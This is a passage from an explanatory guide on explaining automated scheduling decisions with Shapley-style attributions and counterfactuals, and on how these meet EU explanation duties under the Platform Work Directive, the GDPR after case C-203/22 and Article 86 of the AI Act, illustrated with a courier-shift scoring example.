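| Reference | Job B, which scored 12 |
| Attributions | Priority −17, waiting time +6, GPUs −4, total −15 |
| Interaction | Each hour of waiting adds 3 points for a high-priority job and 1 for an ordinary one. This interaction accounts for −3 of the priority attribution and −3 of the waiting-time attribution. |
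| Uncertainty | The calculation covers all eight combinations of features, so it has no sampling error. Against a typical job, the attributions would be 0 for priority, +2 for waiting time and −6 for GPUs. |
| Not covered | Free capacity, the reasons for the priority rule, whether job A is in the right priority class, and what change would start job A |

This scheduler uses a fixed formula. For a trained model, the uncertainty row should also give the standard errors and the results of retraining, such as "priority was the main reason in 23 of 25 retrained versions".

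*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making people check a recommendation, for example by asking why it might be wrong. Here the screen could prompt the operator to confirm both jobs' priority classes before approving the order. This takes time, so it suits disputed or high-stakes decisions better than routine ones.

Fischer and colleagues argue for wording explanations in terms their audience already uses. For the owner of job A, those terms are priority, waiting time and the size of the request, so the owner doesn't need the scores.

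> Job B started before your job because it had a higher score and only one of them could start. It scored higher mainly because it has high priority and your job has ordinary priority. Your job also asked for more GPUs, which lowered its score by a smaller amount. Its longer wait raised its score, but not enough to make up the difference. We calculated these reasons exactly by comparing your job with job B, but a comparison with another job could give different reasons. Compared with a typical job, for example, your GPU request would matter most. This explanation is not advice on how to get your job started sooner. Asking for 4 GPUs, like job B, would not have put your job first. Nor does it show whether the priority rules are fair or whether your job is in the right class. Our records show ordinary priority, a wait of 5 hours and a request for 8 GPUs. You can contact us if any of these is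 wrong.

The last paragraph gives owners something to act on, since they may know about an error the operator cannot see. If job B's details are confidential, the operator can compare job A with all the jobs that started while it waited, but must then recompute the attributions and change the wording to match.

Neither the staff version nor the job owners' version has been tested in a trial, but an operator with enough staff and users could run one. The trial would randomly assign staff to see the scheduler's decision alone, with the attributions, or with the full table. It would include decisions known to be wrong and count how many right and wrong decisions each group accepted. Job owners could read their version and then answer questions, such as whether requesting 4 GPUs would have started the job and whether the priority rules are fair. The correct answer to the fairness question is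 that the explanation does not cover it.

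## Checking an attribution against a legal duty to explain

Some operators have a legal duty to explain their scheduler's decisions. In the European Union, these duties are most detailed for platforms such as food-delivery apps, which use software to offer shifts and orders to couriers. The duties come from the Platform Work Directive, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The provisions discussed here set out what people must be told, but they do not mention Shapley values or any other explanation method, so the platform has to work out whether its attributions supply the required information.

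### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers companies that organise paid work through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It would not normally cover a hospital that uses software to roster its own nurses. But Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that the directive may cover many companies that do not think of themselves as part of the gig economy.

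The rules on automated decisions protect self-employed couriers as well as employees. They apply to systems that "take or support" decisions about matters such as work assignments, pay and working time, so a platform cannot avoid them by having a manager approve whatever the scheduler recommends.

Article 9 requires a general description of each system, including the main parameters, "the relative importance of those main parameters", and how a worker's personal data or behaviour influences decisions. The platform must provide this description in writing, in clear and plain language.

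| Who receives it | How detailed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Concise, covering the systems that directly affect them | By the first working day, before changes that affect working conditions, and on request |
| Workers who ask for more | Comprehensive, covering all relevant systems | On request |
| Workers' representatives | Comprehensive, covering all relevant systems | Before the platform uses a system, before changes that affect working conditions, and on request |
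| National authorities | Comprehensive, covering all relevant systems | On request |
| Job applicants | Concise, covering only the systems used in recruitment | Before recruitment starts |

Article 11 lets a worker ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. The platform must give one "without undue delay", orally or in writing, and provide a contact person who is trained and authorised to discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind the decision.

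More serious decisions require a written statement of reasons, even if the worker does not ask for one. These decisions include suspending an account, refusing payment and changing an essential part of the contract. The statement must arrive by the day the decision takes effect.

A worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation.

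The preamble to the directive says that the right to an explanation should also cover "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions". This matters to a courier who complains that the app has stopped offering good shifts. Article 11 itself mentions only "any decision", so a platform could dispute how far the right extends. Article 11 also excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms.

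### National laws after the December 2026 deadline

A directive instructs member states to change their laws, so a courier usually cannot rely on it against a private platform until national law contains the same rights. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to make the changes. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported the next day that only four of the 27 had done so. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia.

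About ten other countries had completed consultations or published plans, as 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had met parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The European Commission can now start proceedings against the countries that missed the deadline, and the Court of Justice can eventually fine them.

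Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026) reports that Italy's law requires platforms to provide a written explanation within 15 days of a request and to answer a request for review within 14 days. Couriers will be able to find out how much customer reviews affect their work. Fines normally range from €3,000 to €10,000 but can reach €60,000 when a violation affects at least 50 workers and concerns a matter such as pay or dismissal.

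The Italian data protection authority supported the draft law but warned that platforms could face two penalties for the same conduct, one from the authority and one from the labour inspectorate. According to Key4biz's *Più tutele per rider e lavoratori gestiti da piattaforme digitali* (2026), the overlap included the rules on algorithmic transparency.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

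The GDPR already applies in every member state, so it is especially important to couriers in countries without a new law. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them, but it is narrower than the directive because it covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing access to the app would probably be significant enough, but losing one shift might not be.

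In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice explained what this information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled that this did not explain how it had reached her score.

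A second Austrian court had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must disclose. Its expert recommended giving CK the formula, the personal data used, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores calculated with the same rule over a year, so she could check the information.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the system used, and the system's complexity is no excuse for not providing it.

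The Court of Justice also said that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which a variation in her personal data would have led to a different outcome. The Court therefore accepts a counterfactual as one possible form of explanation, but doesn't require one or promise that it will always be enough.

Dun & Bradstreet gave CK information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had led to a refusal. The Court also ruled that the company must explain any difference between the result it gave her and that of the actual assessment. A platform should take the same care with surrogate models and averages over retrained models, since both can describe a procedure that did not produce the disputed decision.

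### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can ask for an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions about them and of the main elements of those decisions. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, says the duty falls on the organisation using the system, not the one that built it. It also says the right covers decisions in which a person acted on the system's output.

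The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. A scheduler that favours couriers with high acceptance rates fits this description, while one that always offers an order to the nearest free courier might not.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. It could therefore matter more to warehouse staff whose employer uses AI to assign shifts than to couriers with rights under the directive.

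Its original starting date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, sections 1 to 3 of chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

Article 86 is in chapter IX and, if its own date did not change, has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of chapter III. A worker who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would probably have to argue that a system can count as high-risk before that rule applies. An employer can safely plan to have explanations ready by 2 December 2027, but should get legal advice about earlier requests.

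### One refused shift, three explanations

Suppose a platform offers a Friday evening shift to the couriers with the highest scores:

score = 0.5A + 10C − 8L

A is the percentage of orders the courier accepts, C is the average customer rating out of 5, and L is the number of late cancellations in the past month. One courier accepts 80 per cent of orders, has a rating of 4.5 and has cancelled late three times. Her score is 40 + 45 − 24 = 61. The lowest score that earned a place was 70, so she did not get the shift.

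The couriers who did get it averaged a 90 per cent acceptance rate, a rating of 4.6, one late cancellation and a score of 83.

- Local attribution: compared with those couriers, she lost 16 points for late cancellations, 5 for her acceptance rate and 1 for her rating.
- Global ranking: suppose the mean absolute attributions over all couriers are 9 for acceptance, 4 for rating and 3 for late cancellations. Acceptance then ranks first and late cancellations last, because few couriers cancel late.
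- Counterfactual: with one late cancellation instead of three, she would have scored 77 and got the shift. Even a perfect rating would have raised her score only to 66.

Late cancellations come last in the global ranking, although they were the main reason this courier did not get the shift. A platform would mislead her if it answered her question with its general description.

### Which explanation meets which duty

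The table gives an interpretation, since the legal texts do not discuss these methods.

| Duty | Local attribution | Global ranking | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive, Article 9: general description | Too specific | Useful, but lacks direction and rules outside the model | Useful as an example |
| Directive, Article 11: explanation of a decision | Useful for the part based on the score | Can mislead | Useful addition |
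| Directive, Article 11: written reasons for a serious decision | Explains the system's recommendation only | Not enough | Useful addition |
| Directive, Article 11: reply to a request for review | Useful if recalculated from checked data | Not enough | Shows whether an error changed the result |
| GDPR, Article 15, after C-203/22 | Useful, but may omit data the system used | Useful background | A form the Court accepts as possible |
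| AI Act, Article 86 | Can help identify the main elements | Not enough | Useful addition |

#### The general description

The directive does not define "relative importance", and different definitions give different rankings. In the example, one point of customer rating adds 10 points to the score, one late cancellation subtracts 8, and one percentage point of acceptance rate adds 0.5. Customer rating ranks first by these weights, but acceptance rate ranks first by mean absolute attribution because couriers differ much more in their acceptance rates than in their ratings.

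Weights and attributions are both useful, but neither is enough alone, because weights depend on the units and absolute attributions do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. The platform could write: "Your acceptance rate usually makes the biggest difference. A late cancellation lowers your score as much as a drop of 16 percentage points in your acceptance rate." From this, couriers can learn the relative importance of the features and how their own behaviour affects the result. In a learned model with interactions, a late cancellation may not always equal the same drop in acceptance rate, so the platform would need to give examples for typical couriers.

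The description also has to cover rules outside the model. If the platform first removes everyone who has already worked 40 hours and then calculates scores for the rest, the hours limit could decide who works on Friday.

Article 9 covers the parameters that a system takes "into account". This favours interventional attribution, because conditional attribution can credit data that the scheduler never reads. Conditional attribution may still help platforms meet a separate duty under Article 10 to evaluate, at least every two years, how their systems affect workers, including their equal treatment.

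Regular retraining could create extra work because workers must be told in advance about changes that affect the organisation of work, and a new feature ranking could be evidence of such a change. Retraining can reverse the order of related features by chance, so the platform should group those features before it publishes a ranking.

#### The individual decision

A local attribution is a good starting point for explaining why the courier missed the Friday shift, if the explanation identifies the comparison group. The explanation should also include the lowest successful score, or at least mention that there was one, because her score alone did not decide the result, and she might have got a shift with the same score on a quiet Tuesday.

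If she complains about a whole month of refusals, the platform can add up the signed attributions for all the shifts she wanted. The total might show that late cancellations counted against her most over the month, or that her acceptance rate mattered more after a certain date. A single decision or a ranking for all couriers would not show this.

The directive requires a human to decide whether to suspend an account, so an attribution covers only part of that decision. It can explain why the system flagged the courier, but the written statement must also give the reasons of the person who agreed to the suspension. If that person cannot give any reasons beyond the system's score, the courier has grounds to question whether a human really made the decision.

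#### The data used

Under C-203/22, people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. The platform should list these data from the model's inputs rather than from a chart of attributions, because a feature that the scheduler used can still have an attribution of zero.

It also has to explain the list in words. The directive and the GDPR both require clear and plain language, and a SHAP plot alone is unlikely to meet that requirement, because even data scientists often misread them.

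#### The review

Suppose the courier says that two of her late cancellations happened because restaurants had closed early. If the platform agrees, it should correct the number from three to one and run the scheduler again. Her score becomes 77, so she would have got the shift without the error. If only one cancellation was wrongly counted, her score becomes 69 and she still would not have got the shift.

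She would have known from the attribution of −16 which data to check, but only the new run shows whether the mistake changed the decision. If it did and the mistake also violated her rights, the platform would have to offer her compensation, because it can no longer give her the shift.

The platform can carry out this review only if it has kept the model version, her data and the other couriers' scores from that Friday. It should also complete its stability checks before anyone asks for a review, because two weeks may be too short to retrain and test a large scheduler.

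### Trade secrets and other people's data

Platforms have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. A competitor could copy a scheduler that took years to develop, and couriers could learn to raise their scores without providing a better service. Exact attributions can reveal more than a platform expects. In the example, the courier had two more late cancellations than the comparison group and lost 16 points, so each extra cancellation lowered her score by 8. By repeating the calculation for the other two features, she can work out the whole formula from a single explanation. Working out a more complex model would take more explanations, but couriers can pool theirs to get them.

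In C-203/22, the Court of Justice recognises a company's interest in protecting trade secrets but does not let the company decide for itself what to withhold. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person can see. The Court also ruled that a country cannot settle the matter in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

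The directive gives platforms even less room to refuse. Articles 9 and 11 contain no exception for trade secrets, and Article 21 lets national courts order platforms to disclose confidential evidence, with measures to protect it. Workers' representatives can also consult an expert when a platform plans to introduce or substantially change a system. The platform must pay for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country and the cost is proportionate.

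In most cases, the platform can protect its formula and still give a useful explanation. It could tell the courier that late cancellations accounted for most of the gap, that her acceptance rate accounted for a smaller part, and that she would have got the shift with one late cancellation instead of three. It could keep the exact attributions, the comparison data and the model for an authority or court that needs to check these statements.

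Other couriers' privacy is harder to protect. Comparing a courier with the person who got the shift could reveal that person's rating and cancellations. Using an average helps when many couriers got shifts, but if only one did, the average is that courier's own record. The platform could then use everyone who got a similar shift in the past month as the reference, and say so to the courier receiving the explanation.
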